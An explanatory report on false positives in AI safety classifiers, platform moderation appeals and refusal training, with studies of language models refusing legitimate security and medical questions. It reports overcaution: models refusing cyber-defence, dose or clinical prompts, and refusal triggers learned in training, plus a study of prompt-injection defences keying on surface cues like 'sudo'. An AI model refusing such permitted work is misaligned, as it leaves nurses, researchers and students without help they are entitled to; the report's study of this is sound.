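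A threshold also reflects a judgement about which error is worse. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general rule for such choices. Let p be the probability that a request is misuse, B the cost of a wrong block and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the request has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, and allowing it has an expected cost of pM. Blocking is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)B, or:

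p / (1 − p) > B / M

The operator should block a request when its odds of misuse exceed the harm of a wrong block divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, that threshold is 1 to 1,000, and most of the blocked requests may be legitimate. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably genuine. Youden's J, a common measure that subtracts the false positive rate from the detection rate, does not depend on the base rate or on these harms.

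In the chatbot example, the classifier blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, or about 53 legitimate requests for each harmful one. Taken together, the blocks are worthwhile if a miss does more than 53 times as much harm as a wrong block. But an operator choosing a threshold needs to consider the extra requests that a lower threshold would block. If Iris had the same error rates on the chatbot's million requests as in its own test, its 5% setting would block about 79 harmful requests and 50,000 legitimate ones, or about 640 legitimate requests for each harmful one. Moving to the 10% setting would block 10 more harmful requests and another 50,000 legitimate ones, or 5,000 for each additional harmful one. An operator who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrong block should choose the 5% setting.

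The rule needs a probability, and a classifier's score may be a poor substitute. Suppose half of a classifier's training examples were harmful, and 83% of those that scored 0.83 were harmful, so the odds of harm at that score were about 4.9 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 real requests is harmful, Elkan's correction for a change in base rate lowers the odds to about 1 to 2,000. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless requests each look the same in training and in use, which isn't true under distribution shift. Scores can also be unreliable before any correction. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two of the strongest classifiers it tested, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable estimates of their own confidence.

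### The argument from catastrophe

The best decision depends on a harm's base rate multiplied by its severity, so it stays the same if the harm becomes ten times rarer but ten times as severe (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010). Anthropic used a similar argument when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic".

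An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a wrong block costs a biologist an hour's work, worth $100, and one in 10,000 missed misuse requests leads to an outbreak costing $1 trillion. The average miss then costs $100 million, so the operator should block any request with odds of misuse above one in a million. A precision of 2%, or even 0.001%, would be more than enough to justify blocking.

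With numbers like these, the rule could justify blocking a school pupil's question about cells. The result depends mostly on M, which nobody has measured and which should include only the harm that a block would prevent. If 99 of every 100 people whose misuse the system blocks get the same help from a textbook, a reworded request or another AI product, a block prevents an average of $1 million of harm instead of $100 million, and the threshold odds rise from one in a million to one in 10,000.

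Legitimate users already switch to other tools. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), on the blog bede.im, describes a test with a question about saponin, a compound that laboratories use to break open human cells in patient samples to study the microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, all answered. Joshua Quick, the molecular biologist who wrote the question, scored the best two answers at 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's at 75%. In computer security, Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some researchers have left restricted American models for open ones, some of them Chinese.

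Developers of open-weight models have little control over how people use the models they download. The UK AI Security Institute writes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that people can often remove these models' safety classifiers and undo their safety training with few resources. When a blocked user switches to an open-weight model, the developer that blocked them can no longer monitor their use, so the block can make later misuse harder to detect.

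These examples do not show that blocks are useless. The saponin test used one harmless question, and a model that answers it well may still be unable to help with a weapon. A block prevents more harm when no unrestricted model can do the same task, so the argument from catastrophe is stronger for tasks that only the most capable models can do than for questions that a textbook answers.

The cost of a wrong block also varies, from more than $100 if it delays a vaccine trial to less if the user gets a good answer from a fallback model. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes the same point about fraud: a system that prompts a callback to the customer before a large transfer may justify more false alarms than one that blocks routine calls. An operator can therefore set a low threshold for a second check and a much higher one for a refusal. The odds of misuse also vary between users,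 and a verified credential can lower them enough to change the decision on an identical request.

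## Automated removal on social platforms, and what appeals show

Large social platforms already treat an automatic block and a second check as separate steps. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes in *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) how it brings in human reviewers when it is less confident in its software.

Suppose the nurse uploads a photo of a patient's rash. Many platforms first compute a hash, a short code used to recognize copies of an image, and compare it with hashes of images people have already identified as illegal. Only a copy of a listed image should match, so a new photo normally passes. A classifier then scores the photo and its caption. If the score is high enough, software removes the post immediately. If the score is middling, the post joins a queue for human review, along with posts that users have reported.

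AI companies use the same two tools on uploads. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 14,632 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse reports, 12,614 from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for images not in the hash database (Anthropic, 2026).

After a removal, the author should receive a notice and a chance to appeal. YouTube gives creators 30 days to appeal, and a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision considers the case, according to Google's *Appeals*. Some users can then appeal outside the company. The Oversight Board, a panel Facebook created, makes rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts that the company must follow. People in the European Union can also take disputes to independent bodies under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but platforms don't have to follow those bodies' decisions.

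Platforms usually publish the share of removals that software detected, which is easy to mistake for the share that software decided alone. TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos between April and June 2026, and its automated systems detected 97.4% of the violations, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). IANS's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026) reported that YouTube removed about 11 million videos in the same quarter and first flagged 98.6% of them automatically. Reviewers check flagged videos against all of YouTube's rules, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, so a person may have approved many of these removals.

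### Breast cancer images on Instagram

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink image to Instagram as part of a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing uncovered nipples. Facebook (now Meta) banned nudity but expressly allowed nipples for breast cancer awareness. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a classifier trained to identify nudity removed the post without human involvement. Facebook's software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image.

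The user appealed. Facebook had said that not every appeal would reach a person, and the Board did not establish whether this one had. Facebook noticed the mistake only when the Board chose the case, and it restored the post in early December, more than a month after the campaign had ended. It then asked the Board to drop the case because no disagreement remained. It also argued that it made no difference whether software or a person had removed the post. The Board rejected the request and said that when software alone enforces a rule, the code in effect becomes the rule.

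This was a misreading, since the written rule already allowed the post. Meta improved its software's recognition of text in images in July 2021. During 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. Some of those posts may have broken the rules, so 2,500 is not a count of false positives, but it is one of the few published figures on how automated removal affects a single medical subject.

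The errors continued in October and November 2024, when Meta removed posts about breast cancer by 15 users in 11 countries, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025). The posts included drawings that explained how to check for lumps and photos of nipple tattoos after mastectomies. Meta restored them all, but only after the Board raised the cases. The Board does not state whether software or people removed the posts. In 2021, it had asked Meta to guarantee human review of appeals against automated nudity removals. Meta declined, saying that people already reviewed most such appeals unless capacity ran short.

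### A father's photos for a doctor

Human review does not always catch the software's mistake. *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (New York Times, 2022) reports that in February 2021 a San Francisco father named Mark photographed his toddler's swollen penis, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation. Google's automated tool for detecting abusive images flagged the photos. They were new, so they could not have matched the hash of a known image, and EFF, a digital rights group, attributes the flag to Google's AI.

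EFF also blames a failed human review. Google employees looked at Mark's whole collection of family and friend photos as well as the flagged one, and the company closed his account. He lost his contacts, emails, photos and phone plan, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*. The San Francisco police cleared him, and the Houston police cleared another father in a similar case. Google refused to restore Mark's account, even after he sent it the police finding that there had been "no crime committed" and after The New York Times contacted the company.

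A reviewer who sees only a photo may not know the fact that explains it, which in Mark's case was the nurse's request. The breast cancer post had its explanation printed on the image, so a second look at the photo would have helped the Brazilian user more than it helped Mark.

Missing real child abuse does great harm, so a low threshold for checking photos is easier to defend here than almost anywhere else. That harm does not justify keeping an account closed after the police have found no crime. The Oversight Board accepts that software may need to remove child abuse images quickly, but it still wants users to be able to appeal to a person.

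### A security teacher's strike on YouTube

By 5 April 2019, the date of an archived copy cited by Packt Hub, YouTube's rules prohibited videos that teach people to break into secure computer systems or steal personal data. That July, Kody Kinzie, who taught beginners about computer security on the channel Null Byte, could not upload a video about launching fireworks over Wi-Fi because YouTube had given the channel a strike under the new rule. A first strike stops uploads for a week, and a third within 90 days permanently removes the channel.

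Kinzie complained on Twitter. YouTube withdrew the strike within days and told The Verge that it had flagged the channel by mistake, according to Tubefilter (2019). YouTube tweeted that its policy team had reviewed the flagged video and reinstated it, according to SecAlerts. A person therefore reversed the decision, but YouTube did not disclose whether a person or a machine had issued the strike. SecAlerts attributes the strike to the word "hacking" without giving evidence. In earlier years YouTube had removed hacking videos after viewers reported them or moderators objected, so a person could have made this mistake.

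The rules allowed videos of dangerous acts if their main purpose was educational, documentary, scientific or artistic. ITPro's *White hat gets firework hack restored on YouTube* describes Kinzie's audience as white-hat hackers, who look for security flaws without malicious intent. But attackers can use the same lessons, so a moderator has to judge their purpose from how the teacher presents them. Kinzie also had a popular channel and public support, while a teacher with 50 subscribers would probably have had only the ordinary appeal form.

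### What an overturn rate measures

None of these cases shows how often platforms make such mistakes. People most often estimate this from the overturn rate, which depends on who appeals and who reviews the appeals as well as on how accurate the removals were.

Suppose a platform carries a million legitimate posts in a month and wrongly removes 2,000 of them, along with 8,000 posts that do break its rules. Its false positive rate is 0.2%, and 20% of its removals are wrong. In the table, these errors stay the same and only what happens after the removals changes.

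| | Reviewers catch most errors | Reviewers repeat most errors | Mostly rule-breakers appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong removals | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 160 | 160 | 800 |
| Wrong removals reversed | 140 | 40 | 28 |
| Correct removals reversed | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Overturn rate | 41% | 13% | 8% |

In the first column, 10% of people whose legitimate posts were removed appeal, as do 2% of rule-breakers. Reviewers reverse 70% of the wrong removals that are appealed and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones. In the middle column, they reverse only 20% of the wrong removals, perhaps because they look at the same image without its context, as Google's reviewers did. In the last column, reviewers are as accurate as in the first, but rule-breakers file most of the appeals. A spammer might automate appeals, while a doctor might not bother to appeal over a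 post about a campaign that has ended.

The removals are equally accurate in all three columns, but no column gives the share of removals that were wrong (20%) or the false positive rate (0.2%). Worse reviewers make the platform look better, because each wrong removal they uphold counts as correct. Mark's case would count as a correct removal if Google published appeal figures for such accounts.

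YouTube first published appeals data for the last quarter of 2019, when it removed 5.9 million videos, received 108,779 appeals and reinstated 23,471 videos. Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) took the rejection of about 78% of appeals as a sign that the process was failing creators. It may have been, but an accurate process would also reject 78% of appeals if 78% of the appealed videos had broken YouTube's rules.

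### The limits that appeals do set

Appeals data can still rule out some error rates. Let R be the number of removals, A the number of appeals and V the number of reversals. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, at least V removals were wrong. If reviewers were also right whenever they rejected an appeal, A − V removals were correct, and at most R − (A − V) were wrong. The share of removals that were wrong then lies in this range:

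V/R ≤ share of removals that were wrong ≤ 1 − (A − V)/R

In a later quarter, YouTube removed 9,456,987 videos, received 482,453 appeals and reinstated 72,301 videos, an overturn rate of 15%. The formula gives a share of wrong removals between 0.8% and 95.7%, and the upper limit rises to 100% if reviewers may have rejected valid appeals. The range is approximate because some appeals were for videos removed the previous quarter.

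These totals also leave out the largest group of removed videos, the 54.2 million taken down when YouTube closed 4.8 million channels that quarter. If a security teacher lost a whole channel, its videos would not be counted among the 9.5 million individual removals. Of the individually removed videos, 54.9% had no views, so only their uploaders could have noticed a mistake.

The false positive rate has much tighter limits, because platforms remove little of what people post. In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok users published more than 42.2 billion videos. TikTok removed 188.3 million and reinstated around 6.3 million of them after appeals. If nearly all the videos were legitimate and the reinstatements were correct, TikTok's false positive rate was at least 0.015%. Even if every removal had been a mistake, the rate would have been about 0.45%.

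TikTok can moderate one subject badly without it showing in that range, just as the chatbot's average didn't show how it treated biologists. Suppose, for illustration, that one video in 10,000 taught people about cancer. TikTok could have wrongly removed all of these videos, about 4.2 million, and still made fewer errors than the 6.3 million it corrected.

Changes in one platform's overturn rate over a short period can be more informative than comparisons between platforms. YouTube relied more on software in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic kept many reviewers out of the office. It removed more than 11.4 million videos between April and June, then a record, according to The Verge's *YouTube took down more videos than ever last quarter* (2020). Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 in one quarter, and reinstatements from 41,000 to 160,000, so the overturn rate rose from about 25% to 49%.

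Reinstatements nearly quadrupled while appeals only doubled, so the increase in appeals can't explain the whole rise in reinstatements. The most likely explanation is that software made more mistakes without people to check it. YouTube may also have handled appeals more generously, or a different group of creators may have appealed.

### Checking a sample of removals

A platform can avoid the bias in who appeals by reviewing a random sample of everything it has removed. Meta does this to estimate its precision. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same item, and a third decides when they disagree.

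In the third quarter of 2025, precision (the share of removals that were correct) was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). About one removal in ten was wrong. Wrong removals made up less than one in 1,000 of all posts. This is close to the false positive rate, because most posts are legitimate. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

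Even a small error rate affects many people. Meta estimated that it made more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Hannah Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. In the following quarter, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a brief period, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

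Meta's estimate is better evidence than any overturn rate, but the labellers can repeat moderation errors. If they overlook the exception for breast cancer awareness, they record a wrong removal as correct. They also apply Meta's rules as written, so the figures do not reflect a doctor's objection to a rule itself.

Meta's average precision can also hide errors on a single subject. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts against hundreds of millions of spam items in a quarter, compared with fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Meta therefore measures precision separately for different kinds of violation before it adds up the errors. Facebook's figures for the third quarter of 2025 imply that it removed more than 365 million items in total. If a million of those removals had been on one subject and all of them wrong, they would have lowered Facebook's average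 precision by less than 0.3 percentage points.

The Oversight Board had asked for something similar in its 2021 decision on the breast cancer post. It wanted Meta to audit a representative sample of automated removals, and to publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share that people later reversed. In May 2025 the Board still considered that Meta had not addressed the request for an audit. The precision figures that Meta has published since then combine decisions by software and people, so they don't show how accurate the software is on its own.

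### European complaints and dispute bodies

The Digital Services Act gives users the right to contest platforms' decisions about their posts and accounts. In the first two years, platforms reversed nearly 50 million (30%) of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The appealed decisions include suspensions and reduced visibility as well as removals.

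The act also requires platforms to declare a possible rate of error for their automated tools. A declared rate can be compared with Meta's precision only if the platform checked a sample of all its automated decisions. If the platform counted successful appeals instead, the rate leaves out every mistake that nobody contested.

Independent dispute bodies report higher overturn rates, partly because of how they count. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about six platforms including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the platform did not supply the disputed content, and the centre decided for the user by default. The overturn rate was 88% with those defaults counted as reversals, and 59% among the roughly 2,900 cases in which staff saw the content.

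Most of the staff-reviewed cases behind the 59% were complaints that a platform had left harmful content up. In the 591 cases about removed posts, the centre disagreed with the platform 306 times, or 52%. People who write to an outside body and wait an average of 65 days for an answer probably have a stronger case than most people whose posts a platform removes, so the 52% is weak evidence of how often removals in general are wrong.

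User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, puts the share at 72.1% in cases with a substantive legal review. Where platforms were supposed to provide restricted content, User Rights decided 66% of cases without the full information, nearly all in the user's favour. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation services, so both organisations have an interest in more outside review.

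Winning a dispute does not guarantee that the platform will restore the post. TikTok's final handling of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta's matched in only about 13%. Suspensions are even harder to challenge at Appeals Centre Europe, which received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but had enough material to review fewer than 150. It reversed about 35% of the suspensions it reviewed.

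### Account bans at an AI company

Anthropic reports bans in the same form as social platforms report removals, and its figures have the same weaknesses. Anthropic granted 1,500 of 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). Bans fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and rose to 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026).

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Overturn rate |
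|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew about eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold. These totals are consistent with the company banning more people by mistake, its reviewers getting better at finding mistakes, or the company starting to ban a different sort of account.

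Using the same formula as for YouTube, the estimated share of Anthropic's bans that were wrong in the first half of 2026 is between 0.4% and 96.9%. Many of these bans may have nothing to do with what the user asked. Anthropic's listed reasons include repeated violations of its usage policy, but also creating an account from an unsupported location and violating the terms of service. A successful appeal could therefore come from a virologist whose questions looked dangerous or from a customer whose location the company got wrong.

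The figures count only bans, so they leave out biologists who keep their accounts, however often their questions are refused or passed to a weaker model.

### No figures by subject

None of these sources breaks appeals down by medical, scientific or technical content. Anthropic gives only totals. Google sorts removed videos by the rule they broke, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* sorts appealed and restored posts by policy area, such as hateful conduct. Appeals Centre Europe also sorts its decisions by policy area. Its results for the areas most likely to include medical or technical posts are below.

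| Rule the platform applied | Removals reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 100 | 65 (65%) |
| Violence and crime | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 18 | 10 (56%) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 229 | 111 (48%) |

Medical posts are spread across these rows. A platform might remove a leaflet on drug safety as restricted goods, the nurse's question about paracetamol as self-harm, and a guide to breast examination as nudity. The 229 nudity cases also include artistic photographs, and Appeals Centre Europe does not publish how many concerned health. The centre did describe one post about self-examination for cancer that a platform had wrongly removed under its nudity rules, but one example is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

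Meta could produce the missing figure more easily than most platforms, because it already employs people to label whether posts in samples of its removals broke a rule. They could also record each post's subject. Random sampling would not be enough, though. If one removal in 1,000 concerned medicine, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten medical posts. Meta would first have to search its removed posts for medical ones and then sample those separately.

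## Refusals trained into language models

Developers teach a language model to refuse through extra training called fine-tuning. They collect harmful requests, pair each one with a reply such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and adjust the model until that reply has a high probability. They also include harmless requests with ordinary answers, because a model trained only on refusals would refuse nearly everything.

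Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as:

L = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

The loss increases as the model assigns a lower probability to the desired reply, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count.

These training pairs don't mark which part of a request makes it harmful. One example asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Most of that request is harmless, including the mentions of an office, a cabinet and documents, and the wish for step-by-step instructions. The model learns to refuse in response to the whole text, so it also associates the harmless parts with refusal. Xue and colleagues call them refusal triggers.

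To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request, so that the example became a question about retrieving documents legally and securely. Then they trained a version of Llama 3 that had no working safety training. Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. Afterwards it refused all of them with α at 1, and 71% with α at 0.2. The 71% fell to 45% when GPT-4o made the rewrites less like the originals by dropping details such as the cabinet. The model was therefore refusing the rewrites partly because they resembled the training requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern in harmless prompts chosen for being close to a model's internal boundary between safe and unsafe, which drew far more refusals than a general pool of prompts.

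Fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse requests because of features unrelated to their subject. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines models with extra training against prompt injection. Attacks tend to come late in the prompts used for this training, so a model can get most examples right by relying on position and has little need to learn to recognize intent. When the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a Llama 3 model with this training refused 6% of the questions in first place and 90% of those in second place, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original model. Adding a single word common in attacks, such as "sudo", also raised false refusals by up to 50%. System administrators use "sudo" routinely.

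The nurse's question about paracetamol has the same problem. A developer who wants a model to refuse suicidal people asking for a lethal dose will train it on requests for the amount of a common drug that would kill an adult. The nurse's message is the same kind of request, with a few words added about a protocol.

Researchers began measuring over-refusal with prompts that sound harmful but aren't. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 handwritten prompts that rely on double meanings and figures of speech, such as a programmer asking how to "kill" a process. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 machine-written prompts, including a hard subset of 1,000, and tested 32 models. By 2025 both sets had become fairly easy for models. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the same models refused an average of 12% of XSTest's prompts and 6% of OR-Bench's, but 40% of a new set. The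 new set included only prompts that at least one model had refused, which partly explains the higher rate.

### A student cyber-defence competition

People write benchmark prompts to provoke refusals, so the results are a poor measure of how often models refuse requests in ordinary work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that people had written for their own purposes. The prompts came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Across 2,390 prompts, the models refused 291 times, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

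Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weaknesses in how a system is set up), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9% about responding to incidents, and none about reading logs.

Campbell and colleagues also searched the prompts for 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained one and 11.2% of those that didn't. But the models don't seem to be simply filtering keywords, because attack words and claims of authorisation together predicted refusals with an AUC of only 0.572. The AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is chance. Predictions from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, reached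 0.827.

The two results fit together because attack words were rare. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained one, and that these prompts account for about 36 of the 291 refusals. An attack word nearly triples the risk of refusal, but a predictor that looks only for such words cannot identify the other 255 or so refusals. Embeddings represent the meaning of every prompt, with or without an attack word. A question about how a piece of malware survives a restart contains none of the 11 words, yet it is close in meaning to a request for malware that does so. Refused prompts also clustered. Among the ten prompts nearest in meaning to a refused one, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% for an answered one. Xue and colleagues' account of refusal training would predict this pattern, although Campbell and colleagues leave open what the models' boundary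 represents.

The study counted refusals by using software to search responses for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which weakens some of these figures. A complete answer to a question about malware could easily contain either phrase and be counted as a refusal. In a check of 200 responses, the software flagged 100, while human labellers found 70 refusals and disagreed with the software on 40 responses, so 35 of the 100 flagged responses were not refusals and 5 of the 100 unflagged ones were. If those error rates held for the full set, the overall refusal rate would stay at about 12%, because missed refusals among the far more numerous unflagged responses would roughly offset the false flags. The gap between prompts with and without attack words would narrow, from 30.5% against 11.2% to roughly 23% against 12%. It would narrow further if answers about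 attacks were especially likely to contain the phrases.

The comparisons are also observational. Campbell and colleagues describe the prompts with and without attack words as equivalent in meaning, but the prompts concern different tasks, which may explain some of the difference in refusals. Not every refusal was a misreading. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, which is legitimate only with the owner's permission.

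### Claiming to be authorised

The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side in the competition), and 11.6% of those that did not. Among prompts with an attack word, the rate was 50.0% with a claim of authorisation and 28.7% without. The percentages imply that the 50.0% rate, which has drawn attention as the highest in the study, is based on about ten prompts.

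Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when a request sounded bad, which would produce the same gap even if the claim had no effect on the models. To test this, Campbell and colleagues had the claims removed from the prompts and reran them. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Llama had refused to help with the password program when the student said it was for a competition try-out "to train our cyber athletes", but it gave an outline when the prompt instead mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge" and improving skills.

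The rewriting test is better evidence than the raw comparison, but it probably overstates the effect. The paper describes rewriting prompts that the models had refused. A chatbot's replies vary between attempts, so some of those prompts would have been answered on a second try without any change, and the paper doesn't report resubmitting them unchanged. The rewrites also changed more than the claim, as the password example shows.

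Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why a claim of authorisation might backfire. It may signal that the request is sensitive, or models may have learned to associate it with attackers, who often pretend to be security researchers. If harmful requests in the training data often included a false claim of authorisation, models would learn to refuse when they encountered one. Developers of security agents often state in the system prompt that the agent has permission to analyse threats. The study did not test agents, but an agent refused for the same reason might be unable to rephrase its request as a student can.

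All three models date from 2024. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the closest test of newer ones, gave 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, dual-use prompts on security and six other subjects. Outright refusals were so rare that the paper leaves them out of its main table. This suggests that outright refusal of ambiguous requests has become uncommon, but it doesn't show that the students would now get answers, because a language model wrote the prompts and the study did not vary claims of authorisation.

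Such comparisons over time are unreliable because the prompt sets differ. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 sets of requests for malicious code and concluded that their refusal rates measure different things. None of the 13 reported a standard measure of agreement between labellers on what counts as a refusal. Refusal rates also depend on the form of the request. In an unpublished test by the same researchers, 13 coding models refused nearly all requests to explain something harmful, but were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points less likely to refuse to write the matching code.

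### Medical questions

Language models now refuse very few ordinary clinical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44%, GPT-5.4 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash none. GPT-4o refused none of the questions in English, but 2% of those in Zulu and 1.5% of those in Swahili. A reply counted as a refusal only if it declined to answer and offered nothing of substance, so vague answers were not counted.

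*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested whether models would follow false medical evidence and found no refusals in a random sample of 1,600 answers, so the true refusal rate for those questions is probably below 0.2%. The lack of refusals is only partly good news, because some of the questions were potentially hazardous and the models often followed the misleading evidence.

The few remaining refusals tend to involve professional subjects. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), mostly questions about psychiatric drugs and requests about a patient's care phrased as if from a clinician. Claude Fable 5 refused three (0.5%), all about neurodegeneration, such as biological markers of Alzheimer's disease. The other 18 models refused none. Both Claude models returned an empty reply with a refusal code, so a separate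 classifier may have been responsible. A classifier would fit the biological subject matter of Fable 5's three refusals and would help explain why Okonkwo and colleagues measured a far higher refusal rate for the same model on general medical exam questions.

A commercial service can also block clinical text in ways its customer has trouble telling apart. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system for answering clinical questions that ran on a commercial model. In 11 cases the service's content filter returned nothing, without explanation, and the missing reply caused an error later in the system. Retrying usually worked. In another eight cases, all involving sensitive clinical content, the model itself wrote a refusal, and correction prompts could not fix it. Counting only written refusals would therefore have missed more than half of these failures. Generating several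 candidate answers to each question helped with both problems, since another candidate might get through.

Refusal rates are much higher on prompts that researchers select for difficulty. For *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 2,306 harmful health requests into 31,920 prompts meant to be harmless. They then tested 30 models and made a hard set of 1,000 prompts that at least ten of the models had refused. Some results from the hard set are below.

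| Model | Self-harm | Drug abuse | Unqualified medical advice | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 60% | 53% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 29% | 53% | 47% |
| Qwen-Max | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.1% |

If each prompt was refused by at least ten of 30 models, the average refusal rate must be at least a third, however well the models handle health questions in general. The set is more useful for comparing models. GPT-5 refused self-harm prompts about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.1, although there were only about 70 of these prompts. Some of the prompts may also warrant caution, because a prompt counted as harmless even if three of seven safety classifiers flagged it as harmful. The results are divided into seven subjects, but none gives a separate refusal rate for questions about doses, which would be the most useful figure for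 the nurse.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a care robot and found that they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, well above other Claude models. Across all 72 models, those that refused more harmless instructions were not significantly better or worse at refusing harmful ones.

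Some apparent refusals result from a chatbot's configuration rather than its safety training. Latt, Aung and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, tested chatbots on 192 questions from callers to a Melbourne clinic. They built two of the chatbots on GPT-3.5 with the same instructions and reference material, but restricted only one to that material. As a result, the restricted chatbot could not answer 24 of the questions (12.5%). Experts judged 69% of its answers correct, compared with 85% for the unrestricted one, and most of that gap disappeared when the 24 questions were left out. A clinic can remove a restriction like this in minutes, without needing the developer to retrain the model.

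In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Claude 3 Haiku refused three of 21 medical prompts that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and none of 17 that did not. In a sample this small, the difference could be due to chance. If three refusals fell at random among the 38 prompts, all three would land in the larger group about 16% of the time. The possibility of bias still deserves a larger test, especially because web filters once blocked health sites found by searching for "gay" more often than other health sites.

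### Training on harmless lookalikes

If models refuse harmless requests because those requests resemble harmful training examples, developers can add harmless training examples that also resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues tried this with their stripped-down rewrites. They trained one copy of Llama 3 on harmful requests plus about 22,000 general harmless ones, and another on the same harmful requests plus just 248 rewrites.

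| | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: everyday requests | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refused: school maths problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
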